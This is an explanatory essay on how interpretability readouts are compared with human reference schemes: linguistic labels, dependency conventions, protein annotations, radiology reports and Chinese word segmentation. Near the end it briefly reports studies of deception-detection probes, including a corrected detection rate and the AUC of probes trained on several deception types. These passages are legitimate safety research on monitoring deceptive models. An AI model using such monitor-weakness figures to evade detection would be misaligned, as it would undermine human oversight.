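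The labels also require different information. A probe can often predict Arg0 just from a word being the subject, but to predict "Buyer" it also needs information that the verb concerns buying. Any model that keeps word identity in its lower layers could produce the observed difference, whatever roles it represents. A useful control would split PropBank's five labels by groups of verbs until there were 189. If the probe for these artificial labels also shifted to lower layers, FrameNet's particular roles wouldn't be needed to explain the result.

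The German and English PropBanks share a name but number roles differently. The probe for German PropBank behaved like those for VerbNet and FrameNet, while the probe for English PropBank did not. Kuznetsov and Gurevych attribute this to how the German labels were made. Other researchers had converted them from FrameNet annotations and kept the numbering consistent within each type of situation, whereas English PropBank numbers roles without reference to such types. The explanation is plausible, but the German data also had twice as many PropBank labels as the English data and less than a quarter as many arguments.

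Kuznetsov and Gurevych also tested a scheme without role categories. People rate each argument on 11 properties, such as whether the participant acted deliberately or changed possession. Researchers can compare a model with people one property at a time, without first agreeing on a list of roles. The probe's mean squared error ranged from 0.47 for sentience to 1.29 for physical existence, though these figures are hard to interpret without knowing how much the human ratings varied.

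### Leaving disputed directions out of the score

When a researcher wants to know whether a readout has found any sensible tree, an ordinary score can mislead, because it penalizes trees that follow a different convention from the gold scheme. *Neural Bi-Lexicalized PCFG Induction* (2021) describes a program that learned grammar from text without annotated trees. It beat its competitors at grouping words into phrases but not at choosing heads, because it tended to choose function words where the gold scheme uses content words.

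Schwartz, Abend and colleagues (2011) showed in *Neutralizing Linguistically Problematic Annotations in Unsupervised Dependency Parsing Evaluation* how much such conventions can affect a score. In three parsers that learn without example trees (Klein and Manning, 2004; Cohen and Smith, 2009; Spitkovsky and colleagues, 2010), they reversed the direction of common links by changing at most 18 of several thousand parameters. On sentences of all lengths, the share of words with the correct head rose by 9.3 to 14.7 percentage points.

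The reversed links all belonged to structures whose heads linguists dispute:

- coordination, as in "John and Mary";
- prepositional phrases, as in "in the house";
- modal verbs, as in "can eat";
- infinitives, as in "to eat";
- sequences of proper names, as in "John Doe".

In the *Wall Street Journal* text the researchers used, 42.9 per cent of words belong to at least one such structure. Even the gold labels varied, because parsing researchers were using three different conversions of the same treebank, two of which differed on 14.4 per cent of words in the test section.

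The undirected score, an existing alternative, also counts a predicted head as correct if it is the word's child in the gold tree. But reversing a link usually changes two attachments. Suppose the gold tree for our example follows UD, with "chased" as the head of "room" and "room" as the head of "from", and a readout follows SUD. The undirected score counts "from" as a correct head for "room" because the gold tree links the two words. But it counts "chased" as an error when it is the head of "from", even though this change follows from the first.

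Schwartz and colleagues' measure, Neutral Edge Direction (NED), therefore accepts a word's gold head, its gold child or its gold grandparent (the head of its head). "Chased" is the grandparent of "from", so both attachments count as correct. When the researchers scored two of the gold conversions against each other, the standard score was 85.6 per cent, the undirected score 90.3 and NED 95.3. NED thus removed about two-thirds of the disagreement. It also greatly reduced the effect of changing the parsers' parameters:

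| Parser | Change in standard score | Change in undirected score | Change in NED |
|---|---|---|---|
| Klein and Manning | +9.3 | +1.3 | −3.6 |
| Cohen and Smith | +14.7 | +7.7 | +4.2 |
| Spitkovsky and colleagues | +12.7 | +3.5 | −1.0 |

NED can also change the ranking of parsers. One parser scored 7.5 points below another on the standard score (46.1 against 53.6) but slightly above it on NED (70.8 against 70.2).

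Because of this tolerance, NED gives full marks to a parser that reverses the link between "big" and "house" in "big house", even though linguists agree that "house" is the head. Schwartz and colleagues therefore recommend reporting NED alongside the standard score. NED also doesn't cover every disputed analysis, because analyses of three-word structures, such as "John and Mary", can differ in ways that a single reversal doesn't produce.

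Accepting grandparents creates a larger loophole. Suppose a readout attached every other word in "The dog has chased the cat from the room" directly to "chased". This flat tree contains no phrases and attaches each "the" to the verb instead of its noun, which neither UD nor SUD permits. Against the UD tree, the flat tree's standard score is 5 out of 9, but its NED score is 9 out of 9, because the other four words are attached to their grandparents. Shallow trees are especially vulnerable, since more of their words lie within two links of the root.

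NED isn't entirely neutral between conventions, either. Schwartz and colleagues found that it favoured the convention that a parser's underlying model could learn more easily from annotated examples. They consider this desirable where linguists have no preference, but for interpretability it means that the score can still depend on how well a convention suits the readout method. Because NED accepts links in either direction, it also can't show which scheme a readout follows. To find that out, researchers need to score the disputed links separately, as with disputed intervals in Chinese. Schwartz and colleagues suggested marking problematic structures in the gold trees, which would make this possible.

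### What later studies have confirmed

The two 2020 studies date from the period when most of this research used BERT. *The Grammar of Transformers* (Graichen, de-Dios-Flores and Boleda, 2026) reviewed 337 articles published up to July 2025 and concluded that transformer language models encode a nontrivial amount of syntactic knowledge, and that probing supports this. But 58 per cent of the results came from BERT and its variants, and English was the main language tested. Only 19 per cent of studies used interventions. The review confirms the general finding that models encode syntax, but this is a much weaker claim than that they encode it in UD's form.

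*Mechanisms vs. Outcomes* (2025) also found that probes' accuracy at recovering syntax from models did not predict how often those models preferred a grammatical English sentence to a similar ungrammatical one. So even if UD fits a model's activations better than SUD, the model may not rely on UD-like trees when it produces grammatical text.

Chen and Chin (2026), in *Probing LLMs for Syntactic Structure Beyond Universal Dependencies*, tested a third kind of syntactic theory on 13 newer models with 1 to 27 billion parameters. In minimalist syntax, which Noam Chomsky developed, speakers build sentences in stages called phases. The researchers trained structural probes on UD trees, then applied them to questions in which, by their analysis, UD puts the second subject and its verb one link apart every time:

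| Question | Words between subject and verb | Change in probe distance from the first question |
|---|---|---|
| What did she see **him eat**? | 0 | – |
| What did she expect **him** to **eat**? | 1 | longer in all 13 models |
| What did she think **he ate**? | 0 | shorter in all 13 models |

The changes held at most layers in every model but were modest, typically 0.1 to 0.3 on a distance of 2 to 3. The word "to" could explain the longer distance in the second question, but not the shorter one in the third. Chen and Chin propose that words inside the same completed phase have more similar representations. They acknowledge that this is an additional assumption, since phase theory describes how grammar builds sentences, not how vectors are arranged. Even with that assumption, the theory predicts two opposing effects in the third question, because one phase boundary separates the words while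 a larger phase contains both. The distance shrinks only if the effect of sharing the larger phase is stronger.

The third question also differs from the others in its main verb and in the agreement between "he" and "ate". To control for the main verb, the researchers used "expect" in both the second and third questions. The second still had the longer distance in all 13 models, but "to" alone could produce that difference. The third had a longer median distance than the first in four models, so the reversal that ruled out simpler explanations didn't hold in every model.

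An intervention gave stronger evidence. The researchers left the text unchanged but replaced the activation of a verb such as "expect" with that of one such as "think", and vice versa. They predicted this would move the second subject and its verb in one direction, and "what" and the second subject in the other. All the predicted changes appeared in 8 of the 13 models. Surface differences between the questions can't explain these changes, because the words being measured stayed the same.

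The case for structure beyond UD also depends on how the training treebank handles "him". Chen and Chin count it as the subject of "eat" and checked the distances with an automatic parser, but they mention in a footnote another analysis in which it depends on the main verb. If the treebank's annotators used that analysis for "see him eat" and "expect him to eat", the probe was trained to place "him" two links from "eat" in those constructions, but "he" one link from "ate" in "think he ate". The shorter distance in the third question would then come from UD itself. These labels wouldn't explain why "what" and the second subject moved further apart in that question in all 13 models, since they would put those words closer together. Looking up these constructions in the treebank would show whether the shorter distance between "he" and "ate" is evidence of anything beyond UD.

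## Cases where the reference was incomplete or wrongly divided

Protein databases have gaps, unlike treebanks, where every word has a label even when linguists dispute it. A protein's entry may lack a label because the protein doesn't have the property or because no curator has recorded it, and a scoring program treats the two cases alike. So when a learned feature fires on an unlabelled protein, the researcher has to find out whether the feature or the database is wrong.

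### Matching protein features to labels

Protein language models such as ESM-2 learn from proteins, which are chains of amino acids, much as BERT learns from text. In *InterPLM*, Simon and Zou (2024) trained sparse autoencoders on the six layers of a small version of ESM-2, with 10,240 features per layer. They compared the features with labels in Swiss-Prot, a curated protein database that marks binding sites, domains (long stretches with a shared structure or function) and other properties. The comparison covered 433 kinds of label and 50,000 proteins. They used half the proteins to choose features and the other half to test them.

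Simon and Zou turned graded activations into yes-or-no answers by scaling each feature to a maximum of 1, trying five thresholds from 0 to 0.8, and keeping the one with the highest F1. But an ordinary F1 would have penalised features much narrower than the labels. For example, feature 7653 fires on two positions in each tyrosine recombinase domain, which is hundreds of amino acids long. It never fired outside these domains in the test set, so its precision was 1, but its recall was only 0.011 when counted by amino acid, which gives an F1 of about 0.02.

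Simon and Zou therefore calculated recall by domain, counting a domain as found if the feature fires anywhere inside it. This raises the feature's recall and F1 to 1. The correction is reasonable, but like the tolerant score for dependency trees, it loses some information. A feature that marks a whole domain and one that marks a single amino acid in it can both score 1, so a high score doesn't show that the model represents where the domain begins and ends.

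By this measure, up to 2,548 features in a layer matched a label with an F1 above 0.5, compared with at most 46 of the model's neurons. The features covered up to 143 kinds of label, compared with 15 for the neurons. When Simon and Zou shuffled the model's weights and trained new autoencoders, no feature matched a Swiss-Prot concept, although hundreds matched individual types of amino acid. The matches to biological concepts therefore depend on what ESM-2 learned in training.

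### Missing labels

Feature 939 fires on one amino acid in the Nudix box, a short pattern that recurs in many proteins. All but one of the proteins on which it fired strongly had a Nudix label in Swiss-Prot. In the unlabelled protein, the sequence around the position where the feature fired closely resembled the labelled examples, and the protein's entry in a second database, InterPro, refers to a Nudix motif. Feature 436, which fires along a stretch of about 80 amino acids in peptidase S1 domains, also fired on a protein without the expected label, but InterPro lists a peptidase S1 domain for that protein.

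In both cases, InterPro confirms that the motif or domain occurs somewhere in the protein, but its exact position is still inferred from the resemblance to labelled examples.

Binding-site labels may also be missing for some bacterial glycosyltransferases, enzymes that transfer sugars. One feature fires in a group of these enzymes, most of which have no labelled binding sites. One of them does have labelled sites, and they are right next to the positions where the feature fires. Simon and Zou used this protein to propose binding sites for magnesium and a sugar-carrying molecule in the unlabelled proteins, but they say the proposals need further validation.

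They also conclude that apparent false positives "often" indicate missing annotations. Their examples show that this happens, but estimating how often would require checking a random sample of false positives. The researcher would also need to check proteins on which the feature didn't fire, because correcting labels only where it did fire can only raise its score. Suppose a database labels 100 motifs, and a feature fires on 80 of them and at 20 unlabelled places:

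| Labels used for scoring | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original database | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| After a check of the 20 places finds 15 real motifs | 0.95 | 0.83 | 0.88 |
| After a wider search finds 30 more motifs that the feature missed | 0.95 | 0.66 | 0.78 |

The wider search leaves the feature with a lower F1 than it had at the start.

The possibility that a reference is incomplete or wrongly divided matters for *RumiFold* (Lu, Bau and Jin, 2026), which adapted a general-purpose chat model to predict the shapes of proteins and answer questions about their functions. The researchers trained an autoencoder with 16,384 features on the stored values that the model uses when it answers. They compared the features with Swiss-Prot labels on 100,000 proteins, using 562 concepts that apply to individual amino acids and 8,714 that apply to whole proteins. A feature received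 a label only if it predicted the concept on held-out proteins better than an untrained autoencoder of the same size did. Labels were assigned to 13.7 per cent of the features, compared with 1.1 per cent for the untrained autoencoder. If the trained features passed by luck at the same rate, luck would account for about one in twelve of the labelled ones.

Lu and colleagues call their label scores lower bounds, because a missing annotation counts as a negative. This is true of precision, since adding a missing label can turn a false positive into a true positive but never the reverse. It is also true of F1 if the feature finds unlabelled examples about as often as labelled ones. But curators may have missed some examples because they are unusual, and a feature may miss those too. In the table above, the feature finds 80 per cent of the labelled motifs but only 15 of the 45 unlabelled ones,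 so its F1 falls when the missing labels are added.

The share of features with labels is also a poor measure of how much of the reference scheme they cover. Lu and colleagues trained another autoencoder on the model's input, which comes from a separate protein encoder called ESM-C. It had a higher share of labelled features, but fewer concepts had a feature of their own:

| Autoencoder trained on | Features with labels (%) | Domains and motifs covered (of 179) | Binding sites covered (of 141) | Active sites covered (of 69) |
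|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESM-C input | 21.3 | 37 | 17 | 7 |
| RumiFold's stored values | 13.7 | 64 | 35 | 19 |

Most of the labelled features from the input detected protein families. A researcher who reported only the first column would conclude that the input matched human categories better, but RumiFold did better in the other columns.

### Categories the reference lacks

Filling gaps in a database doesn't help if it has no label for what a feature detects. One InterPLM feature fires on a structural pattern that biologists call a hexapeptide beta helix, which occurs in proteins with different functions. Swiss-Prot has no annotation for this pattern.

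Swiss-Prot concepts covered fewer than 20 per cent of InterPLM's features across layers, so Simon and Zou had the language model Claude write descriptions of 1,200 features. Claude then predicted each feature's highest activation in new proteins from its description and database information about the proteins. The median correlation between predicted and actual values was 0.72. How well a feature matched Swiss-Prot was only weakly correlated (0.11) with how well its description predicted its activation, so a poor match to the database isn't a good reason to dismiss a feature as meaningless. But the test used only the highest activation in each protein, so a description could pass while being wrong about where in the protein the feature activates.

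A reference category can also be at the wrong level of detail. Three features in one cluster fire on the barrel-shaped part of TonB-dependent receptors, a group of proteins for which Swiss-Prot has a label. One is specific to that group and has an F1 of 0.998. The other two score 0.793 and 0.611 because they also fire on barrels in other proteins. Those activations count as errors under the narrow label, but most would probably be correct under a label for barrels in general.

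In *Glyph*, Holland, Kumar and colleagues (2026) used radiologists' reports as the reference. They trained an autoencoder on the outputs of Merlin, a model for abdominal CT scans, and kept the features that predicted at least one of 141 diagnoses one to four years later. For each feature, a language model compared reports on scans that activated it strongly with reports on scans that didn't, and proposed an interpretation. The researchers accepted the interpretation if it could distinguish the two groups with at least 75 per cent accuracy. By this standard, they could interpret 52.5 per cent of the image features, compared with 88.6 per cent of features learned from the reports.

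An image feature called I76 failed this test, although it predicted sepsis and other infections. Because of that association, radiologists looked at the scans the feature retrieved and saw severely distended, fluid-filled loops of bowel. They recognised the finding at once and could describe it, so the gap was in the reports, which had not consistently mentioned it.

Examining the scans that a feature retrieves can show what they have in common, but not how many other scans share that trait without activating the feature. To find that out, readers would need to judge a mixture of scans without knowing which had activated I76. The link between I76 and later infections is separate evidence that the feature tracks something real about patients, since the link doesn't depend on anyone's description of the scans. But it can't show that distended bowel is the right description.

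Another feature, I87, still has no clear interpretation. It was associated with 96 of the 141 diagnoses, and 91, 93 and 73 of those associations recurred in three other groups of patients. By masking small cubes in 15 scans, Holland and colleagues traced its activation mainly to the liver, spleen, duodenum and nearby veins. I87 was correlated with previous gallbladder removal and, less strongly, with liver disease. Neither fully explained its associations, and 52 remained after adjustment for demographic variables and related findings.

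Holland and colleagues suggest that Merlin may have learned a sign of disease that doctors haven't recognised. But I87 could also be a mixture of ordinary abnormalities. A mixture would also predict many different diseases, and could do so at several hospitals. Adjusting for known findings would remove the effects of only those the researchers had measured. They acknowledge that some of their features seem to combine several findings, and they can't tell whether this comes from Merlin, the autoencoder or findings that often occur together in patients. I87 is worth further research, but it can't be counted as a category missing from radiology until someone can describe what the scans share and recognise it in new ones.

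### When the learned feature is at fault

Researchers who expect a reference to be incomplete can explain away almost any mismatch, including those where the feature is defective. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *DECODE*, built a visual tool for finding such defects and had three interpretability researchers use it on 16,384 features of Gemma-2-9B, a Google language model. One of the three noticed that feature 13143 fired on words beginning with "sta", such as "station", "static" and "Stanford", but not on "state", which activated a different feature, 13256. The researcher judged the boundary between the two features arbitrary. Each had seemed sound until the researcher compared them.

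Suppose a text has 100 words beginning with "sta", and 40 of them are "state". Feature 13143 would fire on the other 60, giving it a precision of 1, a recall of 0.6 and an F1 of 0.75 for the category "begins with sta". A researcher determined to trust the feature could raise its F1 to 1 by inventing the category "begins with sta but isn't state". Combining it with the feature that fires on "state" would also give an F1 of 1, without a new category.

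The same could happen in Chinese. A feature that fires at the ends of words might not fire on the particle 的 because another feature fires there instead, and a researcher could easily conclude that the model joins 的 to the next word. Looking for a second feature that fires at the word endings the first one misses is a useful check, as long as the researcher selects the pair on one text and scores it on another.

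Kim and colleagues' tool separates defects in a feature from defects in its description, which a language model usually writes. The three researchers labelled some features and pairs themselves, and a classifier extended their decisions to the rest:

| Category | Where the fault lies | Researcher 1 | Researcher 2 | Researcher 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Description fits | No fault found | 8,403 | 7,567 | 7,319 |
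| No coherent pattern | Feature | 7,123 | 7,369 | 7,613 |
| Arbitrary split between two features | Feature | 57 | 18 | 42 |
| Description misses a pattern in the wording | Description | 70 | 1,187 | 820 |
| Description misses the topic or context | Description | 731 | 243 | 590 |

In all three sets of results, about 45 per cent of features are incoherent, but the number of descriptions that miss a pattern in the wording differs by a factor of 17. Most of these numbers come from the classifier, which was unreliable. On 233 features that one of the paper's co-authors had labelled more slowly with help from a language model, the classifier's labels had an average F1 across the categories of 0.23 to 0.29, compared with 0.60 to 0.65 for the researchers' own labels. The results therefore support the conclusion that incoherent features are common in this autoencoder, but they do not give a precise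 count of each fault.

The researchers also disagreed with each other, mainly about how strict to be in calling a feature incoherent. Cohen's kappa between pairs of them ranged from 0.48 to 0.66. Kim and colleagues note that even the more careful labels reflect one author's interpretation of the categories and aren't independent ground truth. Deciding that a feature is at fault, like the original comparison, therefore requires human labels that experts can dispute. Automatic scores were not a good substitute. A rule based only on scores accepted the descriptions of 58 per cent of the features that the co-author had labelled incoherent.

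### Features with the wrong description

Sometimes a feature behaves consistently but has a misleading description. In *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins*, Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt (2026) tested features of Llama 3.1 8B that a language model had described. A layer 29 feature described as "references to coffee" also fired on "coffin", apparently because it responds to the token "coff". When the researchers suppressed this feature and had Llama continue a sentence about a funeral, Llama used words such as "casket" instead of "coffin". Both results fit a feature for a string of letters, so the description is wrong, but the feature isn't necessarily defective.

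The same model had a feature in layer 18 described as "mentions of coffee and related terms". This feature fired on words about coffee in English, German and Japanese, which a feature for the letters "coff" would not do. Two features with nearly identical descriptions can therefore detect very different things, and a researcher who searched the descriptions for "coffee" would find both.

Another feature was described as "references to exposure to hazards or influential experiences", but it also fired on "exposure" in a passage about photography. Ronge and colleagues leave open whether the feature combines several concepts or the automatic description is wrong. The description "the word exposure" would cover the cases they report, so a wrong description is the simpler explanation. Checking whether the feature fires on sentences about hazards that don't use the word would test this. The examples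 were hand-picked, so they don't show how common such errors are.

These errors can survive ordinary checks because researchers often show human raters only the inputs that activate a feature or neuron most strongly. In *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations*, Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues (2025) point out that this doesn't test weaker activations or show whether everything that fits the description activates the neuron. The strongest examples for feature 13143 might all begin with "sta", and the missing "state" would never appear among them. In their work on image models, Oikarinen and colleagues instead measured how strongly a neuron's activation correlated with the presence of the described concept across all images.

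That method requires labels for ordinary images, where most concepts are rare, so even a modest error rate can make most of the positive labels wrong. Crowd workers gave the wrong answer about 13 per cent of the time, even for clear concepts such as lizards. If 100 of 10,000 images contain a lizard, a typical worker would correctly mark 87 of them but also mark 1,287 images without one. Only 6 per cent of the marked images would contain a lizard, and a neuron that detected lizards perfectly would seem to miss the other 94 per cent.

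Oikarinen and colleagues dealt with this by combining the answers of several workers with an estimate of how common the concept is. If the concept appears in 1 per cent of images and three workers independently say it is present, the probability that they are right is

0.01 × 0.87³ / (0.01 × 0.87³ + 0.99 × 0.13³) ≈ 0.75

A majority vote would treat the same three answers as certain. The researchers also chose images likely to be informative, instead of sampling at random. Together, the two changes reduced the estimated cost of their study from $108,000 to $720.

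### Established categories in brain research

Brain researchers had to deal with doubtful reference categories before interpretability researchers did. Psychiatrists diagnose mental disorders from signs and symptoms. Cuthbert and Insel (2013), in *Toward the future of psychiatric diagnosis*, argue that the resulting categories don't adequately reflect the underlying systems of brain and behaviour, and that this holds back research on causes and treatments. If patients with the same diagnosis have different underlying problems, a brain measurement could accurately track one of those problems and still predict the diagnosis poorly.

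In 2009, the US National Institute of Mental Health began the Research Domain Criteria, a project to develop an alternative to existing psychiatric diagnoses for use in research. It uses dimensions of neurobiology and observable behaviour that cut across the existing disorders. A measurement that matched no single diagnosis might match one of these dimensions. But experts chose the dimensions too, so a good match would still need support from evidence they didn't use to choose them.

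Another approach is to look for categories in the data. In research on emotion, a supervised method learns from recordings that researchers have labelled with emotions such as fear or sadness. An unsupervised method groups the recordings without the labels. *Comparing supervised and unsupervised approaches to emotion categorization in the human brain* (Azari, Westlin and colleagues, 2020) compares the two methods for the brain, the body and subjective experience.

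If the groups don't match the labels, someone who defends the established emotions could reasonably reply that categories can differ without forming separate clusters. Suppose a measurement follows one bell curve for fear and another of the same width for sadness, with equally many recordings of each. The best possible classifier is right 69 per cent of the time when the averages are one standard deviation apart, and 84 per cent when they are two apart. Even at two, the combined measurements form a single hump with no gap, so a method that looks for gaps would find one group.

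An accurate classifier doesn't show that its emotion labels are correct, just as a probe's success doesn't show that one segmentation standard is correct. A different set of emotion labels might work equally well.

The groups that an unsupervised method finds also depend on what the researcher measures. If people moved during half of the recordings, their heart rates might separate movement from rest much more clearly than fear from sadness. The moving and resting groups would both be real, and each would contain both emotions.

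## Deciding whether the model or the scheme is at fault

When human labels and a model's own groupings disagree, neither can show by itself which is wrong. A researcher can still narrow down the cause of a mismatch by making a series of checks in order:

| Step | Question | What the answer allows |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Does the readout recur with new random seeds and pass its controls? | If not, the mismatches count against the method, not against the model or the scheme. |
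| 2 | Do established schemes and competent annotators agree about the item? | If so, either the readout or the label is a mistake. If not, the item is disputed. |
| 3 | Does the readout follow another established scheme at the disputed items? | If it does so consistently, the model fits that scheme better. The first scheme may still be sound. |
| 4 | Which answer do experts prefer when they don't know its source? | A clear preference is evidence against the other answer. |
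| 5 | Does the readout's division predict something that the scheme's doesn't? | If so, the scheme misses a real division. If not, there is no case for changing it. |

The readout is the first thing to check, because a fault there makes every later comparison meaningless. In *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) repeated an earlier study of a deception probe and found a discrepancy in the code that set its threshold. The original study reported that the probe caught at least 96 per cent of deceptive responses while falsely flagging 1 per cent of honest ones. After the correction, it caught 73.2 per cent, a difference unrelated to how deception was defined.

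### Sorting the mismatches

A mismatch in granularity can reveal as much about the reference as about the model. Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Analysis of the Predictive Power of LM Surprisal*, compared one tokenizer's division of Chinese text with the word divisions in three eye-tracking corpora. They cut each text at the boundaries that both divisions shared and classified the resulting spans:

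| Corpus | Same division (%) | Tokenizer finer (%) | Corpus finer (%) | Crossing (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GECO-CN (a novel) | 50.4 | 27.9 | 15.0 | 6.7 |
| HKP (news) | 79.7 | 6.2 | 13.3 | 0.8 |
| MECO (encyclopedia-style) | 62.9 | 27.1 | 6.6 | 3.4 |

Where the tokenizer and a corpus differ in granularity, the tokenizer is usually finer than GECO-CN and MECO but coarser than HKP. Whether it is "too fine" therefore depends on the corpus chosen, although the corpora also contain different kinds of text. The crossings are more serious. In one sentence, the tokenizer divides 这些 / 人才 "these talented people" as 这些人 / 才. These pieces can mean "these people" and "only then" in other sentences, but they are not meaningful units in this one.

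Three strings from Wang and colleagues' study of Chinese readers lead to different conclusions:

| Readout's division | Standards and readers | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| 好东 / 西, in "this is a good thing" | No standard allows it, and it makes no sense | The readout is wrong |
| 这是 "this is" as one unit | Joining and splitting both make sense | A difference of granularity |
| 草地上 "on the grassland" as one unit | A phrase in theory, but often one word to readers | Disputed, so continue to step 3 |

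Wang and colleagues would count 好东 / 西 as two errors, because it creates a nonsensical segment and splits 东西 "thing". A researcher comparing error rates should check whether one misplaced boundary counts once or twice.

For 这是 "this is", it is useful to check whether the readout treats similar strings alike. If it joins 这是 but splits 那是 "that is", it may only reflect how often each string occurs.

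草地上 is a harder case. A small majority of Wang and colleagues' readers kept 草地 "grassland" separate from 上, as the theory does, and 74 of 123 did the same with 天桥 in 天桥上 "on the overpass". A readout that treats each string as one word therefore agrees with a large minority of readers, which is a reason to investigate the scheme but not to overrule it.

### The odds of a label error

When schemes and annotators agree on how to treat an item, a mismatch means that either the label or the readout is wrong. Let e be the share of labels that are wrong and r the share of items that the readout gets wrong. If the labels are yes-or-no and the errors are independent, a mismatch occurs when exactly one of the two is wrong. The share of mismatches that are label errors is then

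e(1 − r) / [e(1 − r) + r(1 − e)]

As a readout becomes more accurate, a larger share of its apparent mistakes comes from wrong labels. If 3 per cent of labels are wrong and the readout has an 8 per cent error rate, only the label is wrong on 2.76 per cent of items and only the readout on 7.76 per cent, so label errors make up about 26 per cent of mismatches. If the readout's error rate is 1 per cent, the figures are 2.97 and 0.97 per cent, and label errors make up about 75 per cent of mismatches.

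Researchers can't directly observe the readout's error rate, r, but they can observe the mismatch rate, m, and estimate the label error rate, e, by having experts recheck a random sample of labels. Then r = (m − e) / (1 − 2e), so a mismatch rate of 10.52 per cent with e at 3 per cent gives the 8 per cent in the first example. The sample has to include items where the readout and the label match, because in that example both are wrong on 0.24 per cent of items, and a check of mismatches alone would miss them.

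The formula fails for a probe trained on labels with the same errors as the test set. If annotators regularly break their own rule for some prefix, the probe learns the mistake and repeats it on the test set, so its output matches the wrong label. Suppose the probe copies two-thirds of the wrong labels and still gets 8 per cent of the correctly labelled items wrong. Label errors then make up only 11 per cent of mismatches, down from 26. If it gets only 1 per cent of the correctly labelled items wrong, the share falls from 75 to 51 per cent.

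When the first probe copies the annotators' mistakes, its measured accuracy also rises, from 89.5 to 91.2 per cent. Random mistakes do much less damage because they have no pattern for the probe to learn. An attention head or learned feature can't copy labels it wasn't trained on, but it may still fail on the same difficult items as the annotators. Experts should therefore recheck the test labels without using the training corpus as a guide.

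### Following another scheme

A readout that departs from one standard may be following another. Checking this again requires a readout that hasn't learned any standard, as well as more than a few favourable examples. Even a readout that was random, like a coin toss, would agree with one or the other of two standards at 60 or more of 100 disputed intervals about 6 per cent of the time.

Rules with exceptions make better tests. Segmentation rules distributed by the Linguistic Data Consortium join the adverb 很 "very" to a one-syllable word if the combination is frequent, as in 很好 "very good", but not if it is rare, as in 很 / 挺 "very straight". A readout that joined 很 to everything would match the first example and fail the second. A readout that passed both might still be tracking the frequency of character pairs, since the rule is also based on frequency. To tell whether it was tracking frequency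 or following the standard, the researcher would need to test other rules from the same standard, such as joining the negative 不 to the word after it.

If the readout follows another scheme, the first scheme may still be sound. *Parsing Through Boundaries* gives the example of 向上 "upward", which can be treated as a single adverb or as a preposition followed by a noun-like word. *Multilingual Grammatical Error Annotation* (2025) attributes the difference between LTP's longer units and the GSD treebank's shorter ones to "distinct philosophies rather than flaws". A readout closer to LTP's division would show that LTP's policy fits the model better, but it wouldn't show that GSD's annotators made mistakes.

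### Judging without knowing the source

Experts should judge the remaining mismatches without knowing which answer came from the model, because knowing the source can change their judgement. *Whose truth is it anyway?* (van der Velden, Loecherbach and colleagues, 2025) cites an Austrian study of political statements in which coders were more likely to read the same sentence as favouring immigration if it was labelled as coming from a left-wing party. Knowing that a division came from a language model, or from an official standard, could influence an expert in the same way.

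For segmentation, each expert could see two divisions of a sentence in random order and choose the first, the second, both or neither. Without the last two options, the experts would have to treat one division as wrong even when the two differ only in granularity. The researcher should also include sentences where one division contains a deliberate mistake, to check that the experts are paying attention, and repeat some sentences with the order reversed.

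Van der Velden and colleagues warn that annotators may agree only because the group is one-sided. In their experiments, people with more political knowledge were more likely to find a position in a sentence that stated none. Experts trained on the Penn Chinese Treebank might similarly agree with its rules because they know them well. A panel should therefore include people trained under different standards, and the researcher should report each group's votes separately.

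### Evidence from outside the labels

Expert judgements are still human labels, so predicting something else, such as the model's behaviour or people's reading times, is a more independent test.

A test of the model should use only intervals where the standard places a boundary, so that the scheme's label is constant. The readout joins the characters at some of these intervals, such as the one before 上 in 草地上, and separates them at others. The test blocks attention across each interval and measures how much worse the model predicts the following text. The standard treats both groups as word boundaries, so it gives no reason to expect a difference. If blocking does more damage where the readout joins the characters, the readout has identified a distinction that matters to the model. The two groups need similar character-pair frequencies, because a frequent pair might be sensitive to blocking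 whether or not the model treats it as a word.

A researcher can predict how long readers look at 草地上 from the length and frequency of the whole string, or from those of 草地 and 上 separately. The division that better predicts times for new readers and texts has the stronger support. Tsang and colleagues reported longer fixations on words with disputed boundaries, which suggests that an effect of word division on reading time is detectable.

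Zhu and colleagues show why one corpus isn't enough. They trained Chinese language models of five sizes and used each model's surprisal, the negative logarithm of a word's probability, to predict reading times in three corpora. Surprisal improved the predictions in all three, although two earlier studies had found no reliable effect in Chinese. But the largest model predicted total reading time best in GECO-CN and worst in MECO, while a medium-sized model did best in HKP. A comparison between two segmentation standards could also reverse from one corpus to another.

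Eye-tracking corpora also come with their own word divisions. When Zhu and colleagues merged words, they could add up total reading times but not gaze durations (the time a reader spends on a word before first leaving it), because the corpora don't record whether the reader looked elsewhere between the merged parts. Researchers can therefore use published times per word to test some coarser divisions, but to test a finer one they need the original record of where each fixation landed.

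An experiment can avoid this restriction. Liu and colleagues describe a 2008 study by Bai and colleagues in which spaces after every character disrupted reading but spaces between words did not. A new version could space the text by the standard for some readers and by the model's readout for others. If the second group read faster, that would be evidence against the standard as a description of how people read, but only the intervention can test whether the model uses the same units.

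### Blaming the scheme for everything

If a researcher can blame the scheme for any mismatch, no result counts against the model. When two standards disagree about an interval, the readout will match one of them whichever way it decides, so even a readout that decided disputed intervals by coin toss would never be counted wrong on them.

To limit the excuses available later, the researcher should take three steps before scoring the test data. These are to list the schemes that count as established, require the readout to follow one of them throughout a given construction, and state what would count as failure. The readout might fail, for example, by producing segments that cross in ways no listed scheme allows, or a division that predicts neither the model's behaviour nor people's.

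A similar danger arises when a feature matches no human category. *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (2026) treats a concept as a set of inputs and suggests that groups of features without a human label are candidates for concepts that only the model has. These groups are only candidates because any collection of inputs forms a set, even an arbitrary one such as words that begin with "sta" except for "state". To show that a candidate is a new concept, the researcher needs to predict which new inputs belong to it and what changes when the feature is suppressed.

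### Choosing the scheme afterwards

Trying several schemes and reporting the best match inflates the score, even when no scheme fits better than the others. If a readout's true score is 0.85 under each of five schemes, and the sampling errors are independent with a standard deviation of 0.02, the best of the five scores will average about 0.87. The inflation is smaller when the schemes agree on most intervals, because their errors are then correlated.

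A study of deception probes shows the effect of choosing on the test data. Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, trained probes using different pairs of honest and dishonest instructions. They included 16 types of deception from an existing list, such as bluffing, concealment and white lies. They measured performance by AUC, the chance that a probe scores a random deceptive response above a random honest one. Guessing gives 0.5. Across ten datasets, the averages were:

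| Probe | Mean AUC |
|---|---|
| Standard instructions | 0.689 |
| One probe chosen on separate validation data | 0.721 |
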